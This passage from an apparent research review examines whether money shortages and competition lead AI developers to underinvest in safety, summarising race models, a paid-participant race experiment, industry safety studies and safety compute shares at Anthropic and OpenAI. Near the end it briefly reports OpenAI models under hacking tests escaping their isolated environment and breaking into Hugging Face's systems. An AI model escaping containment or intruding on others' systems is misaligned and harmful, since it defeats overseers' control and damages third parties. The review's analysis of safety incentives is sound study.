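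Each business adds enough training to reach a target, or none if the provider has already reached it. Competition raises this target, usually above the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit. A safer chatbot lowers a business's costs and helps it take sales from its rivals, so the business gains more than the industry does. With five businesses whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical (γ = 0.5 in the model), Tsoy's formulas imply that a business gains 2.3 times as much as the industry from a small cut in its own costs.

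The provider's training benefits every business, but the provider receives only part of the gain. Suppose it charges a fixed subscription, wins half the gain in each negotiation, and ρ is one half. If the businesses also do some training themselves, the formulas imply that the provider does about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The businesses would jointly pay for more, but they negotiate one at a time. A fee for each unit of use makes matters worse, because it discourages businesses from using the model and leaves less profit to share.

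A legal minimum standard for the provider would increase safety training in the model, but a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market. A subsidy would also increase safety training, at a cost to the government.

The provider in this model need not be short of money. A company as rich as Google could underinvest for the same reason, and longer-term funding would not correct the problem. The model also covers only errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, and its main welfare measure excludes harm to the businesses' customers.

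### Shared research and short careers

Trout argues that developers would neglect safety research even if they could pay for any accident. In earlier work, Trout treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem. Trout now concludes that other problems matter more for the largest developers, and describes this finding as a surprise. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could gain from the compulsory insurance that Trout recommends, but it did not fund the research.

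One of these problems is that rivals can copy the results of safety research, which economists call a *spillover*. A developer must also pay for the research before it sells the product, and the cost is much the same however many customers it has. When several developers divide the market, each has fewer sales over which to recover that cost. Trout expects the shortage of research to be worst in exploratory work, such as finding ways to build AI systems with provable safety guarantees. Developers have more reason to refine training methods they already use.

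If customers can easily switch between products, a firm may overspend on visible safety features instead of neglecting safety. The businesses in Tsoy's model do this to win customers from their rivals. Spillovers weaken this incentive, because a rival that copies the feature wins the customers back. Trout also acknowledges that studies of competition and pollution control have conflicting results.

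Managers may neglect rare accidents for more personal reasons. They often hold a post for only a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter, so they will probably get no credit for a precaution against a once-in-thirty-years disaster. Selling shares to the public can relieve a shortage of money but make this neglect worse, because a listed company has to explain its quarterly results to the stock market. Profitable companies such as Alphabet have the same problem.

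### Which assumptions fit AI developers

The judgment-proof model fits AI developers best for the largest harms. A company with $100 billion could pay for most accidents, but not for one that cost trillions. For smaller harms, whether the model applies depends on the company's cash and on how large a court judgment could be. The model also assumes that victims can prove who harmed them. Where they cannot, even a rich developer will spend too little on care.

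Risk-shifting probably matters less at present. It is strongest when a company's debts approach the value of everything it owns, and investors still value the shares of OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $1 trillion each. But the two companies' compute commitments can have the same effect as debt. If share prices collapsed, shareholders could have little left to lose, while compute suppliers would bear much of the loss if a gamble failed.

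The survival motive fits a standalone developer that is about to raise money, but not every accident would end such a company. Trout thinks a government might support an AI industry it considered vital to the economy or national security. If only one accident in five were fatal to the firm, the developer in the example would launch even with nearly secure funding, by 94.05 to 93.81. An overconfident developer that put the risk of launching now at 2%, when it was really 5%, would also launch, by 93.1 to 93.06. Trout expects such optimism to be common among founders of young companies.

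The assumption that fits AI developers least well is that taking care costs money and brings none in. Testing can find faults that would have driven customers away, and investors may prefer a reliable product that arrives a little later. If testing reduced the chance of funding from 0.60 to only 0.58, rather than to 0.40, the developer would test, because its expected payoff would be 57.4 with testing and 57 without. Such a small reduction is plausible when the tests look for frequent errors that customers notice, but much less so when they check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

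The example also does not specify why investors dislike the delay. They may worry that the company will run out of cash, or that a rival will release a better model first. A rich developer that expects to lose its customers by waiting faces the same calculation, but with its chance of keeping its market instead of its chance of getting funding.

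## Models and an experiment on racing between developers

Researchers have modelled races between developers in which no company can run out of cash. Any corner-cutting in these models comes from rivalry alone, so they give a baseline for judging what losing money might add.

### One race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their race has four steps:

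1. Each team draws a capability c at random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first. Precautions therefore cost a team speed.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels make no difference.

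A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the teams' *enmity*. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but skipping precautions can decide it when µ is small.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain is ε·se/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the extra risk costs it ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the expected cost of ε/n, which happens at

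s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if µ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
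| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the danger because each team has a smaller chance of winning, and so less to lose by taking risks. With five teams, full enmity and no knowledge, each team can expect a payoff of 0.08, compared with 0.20 if all chose complete safety. But extra teams can lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams but 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others.

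Knowledge raises the danger because teams can see when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by gambling. A leader that sees a rival close behind lowers its own safety until the rival no longer gains by trying to overtake. In this model, it is always safest for teams to know nobody's capability, including their own, but when both µ and e are low, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

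That result depends on each team choosing once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If either company's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is high enough, each may hold back. Secrecy makes this harder because a company that hides new capabilities can build a lead before its rival responds. AI developers respond to one another's releases several times a year, so continuous adjustment probably describes them better than a single choice.

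However, a developer that warns others about a dangerous capability also reveals how far its research has got, and *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) shows that this can prompt a rival to speed up. In Ding's model, voluntary warnings still reduce the expected accident risk if the sender's only benefit is a lower chance of a shared accident.

### Races with many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as a series of rounds. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions, at a cost, or ignores them and moves v times as fast. Developers earn a small benefit every round, and the first to finish takes a large prize. A developer that always ignores precautions loses everything with probability p. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

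In a short race the prize outweighs everything else. Two unsafe developers share it v times sooner than two safe ones, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Mutual safety therefore pays them better when v(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/v

But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Because of this temptation, safety spreads through copying only when

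p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If ignoring precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between the two, developers would all earn more if they all took precautions, but they drift towards ignoring them. Above 78%, they choose safety without regulation. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm when the risk is below 33%, because it would slow useful innovation, but they count only the developers' own payoffs. Counting harm to the public would justify precautions at much lower levels of risk.

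In a short race between more than two developers, the range in which safety wins unaided disappears. Having some developers start out safe and then copy their rival's last move does not help. In a long race, where the income from each round matters more than the final prize, safe developers and copiers do well.

This suggests one way losses could matter. A developer that earns nothing from its current products gains little from each round, so the final prize weighs more heavily in its decisions. It may then behave as if the race were short, while a profitable rival in the same market does not.

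### Separating rivalry from impatience

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an illustrative model with three developers to estimate how much of their speed comes from competition for the prize and how much from each bearing only part of the danger. In the model, they take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, set to maximise their joint payoff, would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If competition for the prize is the first of the two causes to be removed, its removal closes more than 90% of that gap. The share attributed to competition falls to 65% when Gan averages over the order of removal, and to 44% if the initial chance of catastrophe is 25%.

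These shares depend heavily on how patient the developers are. Gan assumes that they discount future gains by 0.25% a month, or 3% a year, and then sets the strength of the contest to account for the rest of their speed. On Gan's figures, a discount rate of about 2.8% a month, or 33% a year, would produce the same speed with no contest. A company that must raise money within a year could plausibly be that impatient. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that impatience favours racing. So fitting a model to the observed speed of development cannot show whether rivalry or a need for money is responsible without separate evidence on how much developers discount the future.

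*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, more resources per company always bring powerful AI sooner, but their effect on risk depends on the number of companies. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources can make development safer when there are few competitors, because each can then do more safety work as well as move faster, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. Since money is one of these resources, a shortage of it could weaken safeguards in a market with few developers even if no investor asked for faster growth.

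### An experiment with paid participants

In earlier experiments on contests, people often took bigger risks when this could improve their rank, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took most of the prize. The effect varied with the rules, a person's position and earlier results. These experiments rarely included a risky choice that both sped a player up and added to the danger over many rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) designed a game with such a choice in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

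Participants recruited online and paired anonymously each played a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

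Players who won or tied could then lose everything they had earned in the race, but losers faced no such risk. The chance of this loss was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% group, a player who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

These rules strongly reward a small amount of unsafe play. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, one Unsafe move wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that move carries a 10% risk and gives an expected payoff of about 99 units, compared with 59 if both players always play Safe and tie.

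Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a person's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average.

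The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference was significant in simple comparisons but not in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

The paper's main claims come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. An opponent's Unsafe move predicted that a player would play Unsafe in the next round. The coefficient in the fullest regression was about 0.61, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.8 (e^0.61). A player with a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after an opponent's Safe move would have about a 65% chance after an Unsafe one. This estimate applies to players who had just played Safe themselves and had an average lead.

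The size of this effect is uncertain. The registered type of regression, which accounts for some pairs playing Unsafe more often than others overall, gives an odds ratio of 1.3 (coefficient 0.28, p = 0.057), which is not quite significant at the 5% level. Some of the larger estimate may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than players' reactions to each other.

The evidence that falling behind drives Unsafe play is weaker still, so the paper's title is an overstatement. Being one step further ahead reduced the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter in a full regression that included the player's first move (p = 0.048). Without the first move, the reduction was about a fifth and not significant (p = 0.113). Both estimates apply only when both players had just chosen Safe. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and in a simpler regression,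 being ahead is weakly associated with more Unsafe play overall.

Unsafe moves also put players ahead, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Are More Diverse* that winners in the human data played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. If AI development works the same way, the leading company may have taken the most risks, regardless of how fear affects the companies behind it.

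Pham and colleagues also had language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, the average rate of Unsafe play ranged from 17% to 83% depending on the model, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. But players that can't reliably follow the race are poor substitutes for companies, and one small model that they tested closely worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, although it recalled the rules 97% of the time.

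### What the experiment can show about AI companies

The experiment somewhat supports the idea that risk-taking spreads from one competitor to another. If this happens among AI developers, one company's promise of restraint would be fragile, and rules that bind all of them would work better. Gan reaches a similar conclusion from theory, finding that when one developer slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way.

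The experiment cannot show how much competition contributes, because every participant had a rival. It also does not test the effect of losing money, because no participant was short of cash and those who completed the study received a fixed £2 as well as their winnings. The participants were not executives with investors, staff and customers to answer to, so companies' actual release decisions are better evidence of how executives behave.

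The harm also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas much of the damage a developer causes can fall on others. Losers were exempt from setbacks, even though an AI company in third place can still cause a serious accident. A player far behind could therefore collect the higher Unsafe payments with little chance of a setback.

### Making second place fatal

In a race model, a company's losses could change what happens to it if it comes second. A rich company can try again, while one that depends on investors might not survive. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this risk of failure raises the company's enmity, e. A company that would keep half its value in second place has an enmity of 0.5, and one that would go bankrupt has an enmity of 1, even if it bears its rival no ill will.

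The original model gives every team the same enmity, but its logic extends to two companies with different finances. If neither knows anyone's capability and µ = 1, the results are:

| Companies in the race | Safety of a secure company | Safety of a fragile company | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two secure | 1.00 | – | 0% |
| One secure, one fragile | 0.78 | 0.68 | 28% |
| Two fragile | – | 0.50 | 50% |

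The secure company also lowers its safety, although its own finances have not changed, because its rival's risk-taking makes the secure company less likely to win and a victory by the rival more dangerous. One company's money troubles can therefore weaken safeguards at another. In the mixed race, comparing the two companies would show a safety gap of only about a tenth, even though the fragile company's finances had reduced safety by about a third at one company and a fifth at the other.

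Second place does not yet seem fatal for the largest developers. OpenAI has fallen behind Anthropic in revenue and can still raise money, though it had to lower its target. Falling behind may therefore make money harder to raise without cutting it off, which would put e somewhere between the two cases.

A modified version of the experiment could test whether this matters. Any player could have an accident, whether ahead or behind, and an accident would also take money from a bystander. There would be no payments for individual rounds. Researchers would assign pairs at random to three groups, all tested over the same period:

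| Group | Winner receives | Loser receives | Player who has an accident receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Larger prize | 150 | 50 | 0 |
| Second place fatal | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Winning is worth 100 units more than losing in both the "larger prize" and "second place fatal" groups. If players in the fatal group chose Unsafe more often, the cause would be that losing leaves them with nothing, not that they gain more by winning. Players in two more groups would each play alone and try to reach a target number of steps. Those who missed it would receive 50 units in one group and nothing in the other. The difference between these two groups would measure the effect of needing money when there is no rival.

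Researchers would need about 140 participants per group to detect an effect as large as the difference between the 10% and 60% groups in the original experiment. The paired groups would need more because partners influence each other. Researchers could then repeat the game with startup founders, comparing those who need new funding within a year with those who do not.

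## Studies of safety and finances in other industries

Airlines, factories and mines have had enough accidents and financially bad years for economists to test whether companies become less safe when they run short of money. Most studies find that they do, by modest amounts, but some of the exceptions resemble AI developers more closely than the typical case does.

### Airlines

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) the year before, so that the cost of an accident could not distort the profit figure. After allowing for flight length, experience and routes, a margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with about 7% fewer accidents. For an average airline in the 1980s,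 that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level.

Good managers might make an airline both safe and profitable, without either causing the other. Rose checked for this by comparing each airline with its own average over the period, and the link between profit and safety became stronger. A one-point rise in margin went with about 2.8% fewer accidents at small airlines and 1.8% fewer at medium-sized ones. The estimate for the largest airlines was 0.7% and not statistically significant. From 1981 to 1986, higher margins went with fewer reports of lesser incidents at small airlines but more at large ones, though safety-conscious airlines may report more of their incidents. Rose suggests that the results may differ by size because large airlines find it easier to raise money or because the Federal Aviation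 Administration (FAA) watches them more closely.

Several earlier studies had found little connection between airlines' finances and accidents, but Rose points out that their samples were small. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) summarise a later airline study by Georges Dionne and colleagues (1997). It also linked higher margins to fewer serious accidents, but it found some effect of debt only at airlines that owed more than they owned. Cohn and Wardlaw generally criticise such work for covering few firms in a single industry.

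Madsen's study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 partly contradicts Rose. According to BYU (Brigham Young University), Madsen found that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. If so, the most dangerous airlines are those close enough to their goal to reach it by saving a little on maintenance or training. Rose assumed that each extra point of margin had the same proportional effect, so Rose's analysis could not have found this pattern.

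### Debt and injuries at work

*Debt, Operating Margin, and Investment In Workplace Safety* (Filer and Golbe, 2003) uses government inspections from thirteen large US industries between 1972 and 1987. Among the least profitable firms, those with higher margins had safer workplaces, which agrees with Rose. But among firms with low margins, those with more debt also had safer workplaces. Trout cites the paper as evidence that financial distress makes firms less safe, though only the result on margins supports that claim.

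Golbe and Filer's *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, an earlier version of their study, covers 5,492 inspections at 793 plants and offers several explanations for why indebted firms might break fewer safety rules. Debt may strengthen a firm's motive to survive. It may also change what the firm buys, because lenders prefer equipment they can inspect and seize. Safety rules mostly concern equipment, so an indebted firm may break fewer rules without being any safer. The study's main weakness is that it counted violations, not injuries.

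Cohn and Wardlaw counted injuries and found the opposite. They used a US government survey for 2002 to 2009, with 43,721 yearly records from workplaces belonging to 2,251 listed companies. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. These figures compare each workplace with itself over time. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, Filer and Golbe did not make this comparison.

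In the same comparison, workplaces whose owners had more cash, or took in more, had fewer injuries than other workplaces. But when a company's cash rose or fell, injuries at its workplaces did not change detectably. The link between cash and safety may therefore reflect lasting differences between companies.

Pressure from lenders may itself cause harm. When a company breaks a condition of its loans, its lenders gain more say over how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became less safe after such breaches, and attributed this to the cost cuts that lenders demanded. Earlier research had mostly stressed the benefits of lenders' oversight.

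### Using outside shocks to cash flow

A correlation between debt and injuries has several possible explanations. Heavy machinery injures people and also makes good security for a loan, so firms that use it may have more injuries and more debt. Bad managers may lose money and neglect safety. A fast-growing firm may use up its cash while its new employees are still learning to work safely. Injuries also cost money, which may add to a firm's debt. Ideally, a researcher would give money to randomly chosen companies and see whether their injury rates fell. The nearest substitute is an event that changes some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety.

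Cohn and Wardlaw used three such events. The clearest was a US law of 2004 that let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, for one time only. Companies brought home $312 billion. The test had four steps:

1. Cohn and Wardlaw classed a workplace as affected if its parent company had made foreign profits from 2001 to 2003.
2. They paired each affected workplace with an unaffected one whose parent had similar debt, cash, size and other characteristics.
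3. They measured how injury rates changed in each group between 2002–03 and 2005–06.
4. They subtracted the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group. This removes anything that changed injuries equally in both, such as a general improvement in equipment.

Injuries fell by 0.0006 per 1,000 hours worked, or about 2.4% of the average of 0.0247. The windfall was fairly small, at about 4% of the affected companies' assets, so Cohn and Wardlaw scaled the effect up to a change in cash flow of 14.6% of assets, one standard deviation in their sample. This gives an 8.7% fall in injuries.

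| Event | Affected workplaces | Direct estimate | Scaled to one standard deviation of cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Parent had foreign profits | 2.4% fewer injuries | 8.7% fewer |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Parent had large debts due within a year | 2.8% more injuries | 9% to 12% more |
| Oil prices, 2002–09 | Non-oil sites owned by oil producers | 3.2% fewer injuries when the oil price rose 2.7-fold | 8.4% fewer |

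The range in the crisis row reflects a discrepancy in the paper, which gives 11.9% although its main coefficient implies about 9%.

This design is stronger than a correlation because a company's foreign profits in 2001 are of little use in predicting whether its factories were about to become safer. Injury rates in the two groups had also followed almost the same trend before the tax holiday. The evidence from the other two events is less convincing. In the credit crisis, affected and unaffected workplaces differed in industry and earlier injury trends, and the oil test involved only 150 affected workplaces belonging to 19 companies. Even the tax-holiday estimate lost significance in one of two statistical models when Cohn and Wardlaw paired workplaces only within the same industry, though its size did not change. Their best argument is that three unrelated events produced similar results,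 and that the effects of the tax holiday and oil prices were stronger in companies with more debt.

The method also helps to separate the effects of a shortage of money from those of competition. Cohn and Wardlaw controlled for everything that affected a whole industry in a given year, including a general rise in competition. They were therefore comparing companies in the same industry with more or less cash, which makes this some of the better evidence that money matters in its own right.

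### Recalls and pollution

The people whom an AI system might harm are more like a company's customers and neighbours than its employees, who can respond to the risk of injury by asking for higher pay or leaving. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall products and had more frequent and more severe recalls. They used two events that cut cash flow across whole industries, and also compared companies by how much debt fell due at the start of the financial crisis. Recalls are an imperfect measure of product failures because a company short of money might delay one, in which case the study would understate the link between financial weakness and failures.

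Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, studied toxic releases by listed US companies using government records from 1990 to 2014. They examined three events that made money easier to obtain: the 2004 tax holiday, rises in the value of property that companies could borrow against, and flows of money into mutual funds that pushed up share prices and led companies to sell more shares. Toxic releases fell by 8% to 18%, with an average of about 14%. The third event is especially relevant to AI developers because it involves equity instead of debt.

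*Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Responsibility* (Goetz, 2018) likewise found that plants released fewer toxic chemicals when a change in US monetary policy made it easier for their parent companies to raise money. But the studies are not all independent. Xu and Kim used the same tax holiday as Cohn and Wardlaw, and Kini and colleagues used debts falling due in the same crisis. If companies with foreign profits changed in some other way after 2004, both tax-holiday studies could be wrong.

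Xu and Kim also found that companies moved money for pollution control to areas where breaking the rules would bring heavy penalties and cut back where the rules were looser. Small polluters, which regulators watch less closely, responded much more to a shortage of money than large ones did. Ng, Wang and Yu (2023) similarly found that, across 51 countries, companies short of money did less to cut carbon emissions. Strict regulation reduced the difference, but government subsidies for green investment did not.

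### Safety when business is booming

More money does not always mean fewer accidents, because the boom that brings it in also makes it more expensive to stop work for safety. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used changes in world metal prices to separate the two effects in US metal mines. A higher price gives a mine more cash for safety equipment, but it also increases the revenue lost when digging stops for training or repairs.

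The cost of lost production mattered more. In data from 1983 to 2015, Charles and colleagues found that a 1% rise in the price of a mine's metal led to 0.15% more injuries per full-time worker in the next quarter. Inspectors also found 0.13% more safety violations. New recruits accounted for only part of the increase in injuries, since injuries also rose among workers with more than six months at the mine.

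To isolate the effect of cash, Charles and colleagues looked at companies that owned mines producing different metals. If a company mines both silver and gold, a rise in the price of silver may give its gold mine extra money without making the gold more valuable. Injuries at the mines studied fell by 0.021% for each 1% rise in the price of the company's other metals. A 1% rise in the price of a mine's own metal increased injuries by 0.12%, an effect about six times as large. This ratio is only a rough guide to the relative strength of the two effects, because the researchers did not observe how much money the parent companies passed on.

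Each mine sells at a world price it cannot influence, so it does not win customers by digging faster than its neighbour. The extra injuries therefore came from a good opportunity to earn money, not from losses or a race. Such an opportunity can also tempt an AI developer to put growth before safeguards, even if it has ample cash and no close rival.

### How far this applies to AI developers

Cohn and Wardlaw, and Xu and Kim, measured what happens when companies struggle to fund worthwhile projects. Despite its losses, OpenAI showed little sign of this difficulty in early 2026, though its later struggle to close a funding round comes closer to it. Anthropic has large reserves, so the difficulty hardly applies to it. The studies therefore give no reason to expect weaker safeguards at a developer merely because it reports a loss.

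Much of the evidence concerns debt, but AI developers have raised most of their money by selling shares. The study of broken loan conditions suggests that lenders' demands can damage safety directly. Shareholders cannot demand repayment, though they can refuse to provide more money. Xu and Kim's share-price test suggests that access to equity affects safety too, but it is a single test of listed companies with factories to clean up. The findings on debt may become more relevant as developers' payments on debt-like compute commitments grow.

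Growth is a bigger difference. OpenAI expects to triple its revenue in 2027, so it resembles a mine that is short of cash while the price of its metal soars. The studies of cash shocks imply that safeguards would improve after a successful funding round. The mining study implies that they would improve little, or even decline, if demand were rising at the same time, because each engineer or chip assigned to testing could bring in more money on other work. Comparisons of developers' behaviour before and after funding rounds would need to account for rising demand, since investors tend to provide money when sales are growing fastest.

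OpenAI's losses are also far outside the range that Rose studied. Counting stock pay, its operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was about −135%. Applying Rose's formula to an airline with that margin gives a meaningless figure, 3.7 times as many accidents as at an airline that broke even. Estimating the size of the effect at AI developers will require data from those companies.

Researchers in these industries could count accidents, but even with nearly a thousand in Rose's sample, the main estimate was only borderline statistically significant. Some AI failures are common enough to study this way, such as false answers or successful attempts to get around a model's restrictions, but a catastrophe caused by AI would have no such record. The closest comparison is probably nuclear power. Golbe and Filer report that a 1989 study by Feinstein, which measured plant owners' financial strength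 by their bond ratings, found no evidence that economic incentives affected safety. That may mean that strict regulation worked, or that there were too few serious events to reveal an effect.

Single disasters can still show how cost-cutting leads to harm. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board attributed it partly to a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. BP was one of the world's most profitable companies at the time. The people running a particular site, or an AI laboratory, can lack the money they need for safety even when the parent company is rich.

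Regulators and insurers probably weakened the effect of money shortages on safety in most of these industries. The FAA supervised the airlines, inspectors visited the mines several times a year, and accidents raised employers' insurance premiums. Firms also had their own reasons to prevent frequent accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury cost a company about $99,000, much of it probably in the higher wages that workers expect for dangerous jobs. AI developers face fewer binding rules, and outsiders harmed by a model can't demand higher wages for the risk. These differences suggest a larger effect in AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic are among the most closely watched companies in the world, and a shortage of money had less effect on airlines and polluters that regulators watched closely.

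Xu and Kim's finding on where companies cut back probably applies to AI developers too, because it requires only that managers know which failures will be noticed. A developer short of money would keep running the tests that its public safety framework promises, and cut research or internal monitoring that outsiders can't check. Counting broken promises would therefore understate the problem. The indebted firms that Filer and Golbe studied had few recorded violations, and they may have made similar cuts.

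Studies of several industries, including some tests that account for competition, support moderate confidence that a shortage of money would make routine failures at AI developers more common. If the effects were as large as for injuries and pollution, a severe shortage would increase such failures by roughly a tenth, which is worth preventing but would not by itself make a careful developer reckless. The studies provide only weak grounds for expecting more catastrophes. Madsen's result is also tentative, but *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* cites a similar one for injuries: listed companies that only just met profit forecasts had higher injury rates than those that missed them or beat them comfortably. If AI developers behave in the same way, the riskiest time is when a funding round or sales target is just within reach, and a developer that has already missed its target may be safer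 than one would expect from its accounts.

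## How much computing power, staff and money goes to safety

Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) adds that "AI-driven research and development" used about 12% in the same week. The two categories may overlap, because AI systems can do safety research. EconoTimes does not list the projects that Anthropic counted as safety work.

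The 6% is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve Anthropic's customers, so safety's share of all compute is smaller. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates from company documents that paying customers account for no more than 27% to 38% of Anthropic's compute spending. If research used the other 62% to 73%, safety work took about 4% of the total. Anthropic spent more than $17 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, and 4% of that is about $700 million. This estimate is rough, since one week in July may not be typical and some chips cost more than others.

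Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to devote at least a third of AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that, although the proposal covers a wider range of work, and money as well as compute.

A shortage of chips explains the gap better than a shortage of money. Anthropic has told investors that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity, so extra chips for safety would have meant fewer for other research or for customers. Anthropic had enough money to double its safety compute for nine months, which would have cost roughly another $700 million, less than 1% of the $146.6 billion it had available at the end of September.

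The share can also change without any change in safety work. If a training run that used half of the research compute ended and its chips stood idle, safety's share of the compute in use would double to 12%. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects its figures to shift if developers agree to slow down and plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic considers compute one of the easiest inputs to AI research to verify.

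### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers. OpenAI will not bill customers for the added cost, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026).

It would be a mistake to conclude that OpenAI devotes three times as much to safety as Anthropic. Anthropic's figure is a share of all its research compute, while OpenAI's is a surcharge on part of its work. If the monitored work makes up a fraction c of OpenAI's other compute, monitoring takes this share of the total:

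0.2c / (1 + 0.2c)

That is 2% if the system covers a tenth of the work, 9% if it covers half and 17% if it covers everything. Monitoring catches dangerous behaviour in existing models, whereas much safety research aims to make later models safer. A company could do a lot of one and little of the other.

The monitoring shows that a company with heavy losses will sometimes pay for a safeguard. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, which would not show up in figures for safety's share of compute. But it acted after a serious failure in July, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. After that breach, another incident could easily cost OpenAI more than the monitoring.

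### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI had made a larger promise three years earlier. In July 2023, it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this problem over the next four years.

The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of all its compute, as many people understood it. Suppose OpenAI used 1 unit of compute in the first of four years and doubled its use each year after that. It would use 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units in total, and the pledge would provide 0.2 units a year, or 0.8 units, which is about 5% of the total. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, the share would be only 2%. Both shares would be higher if "secured" included capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

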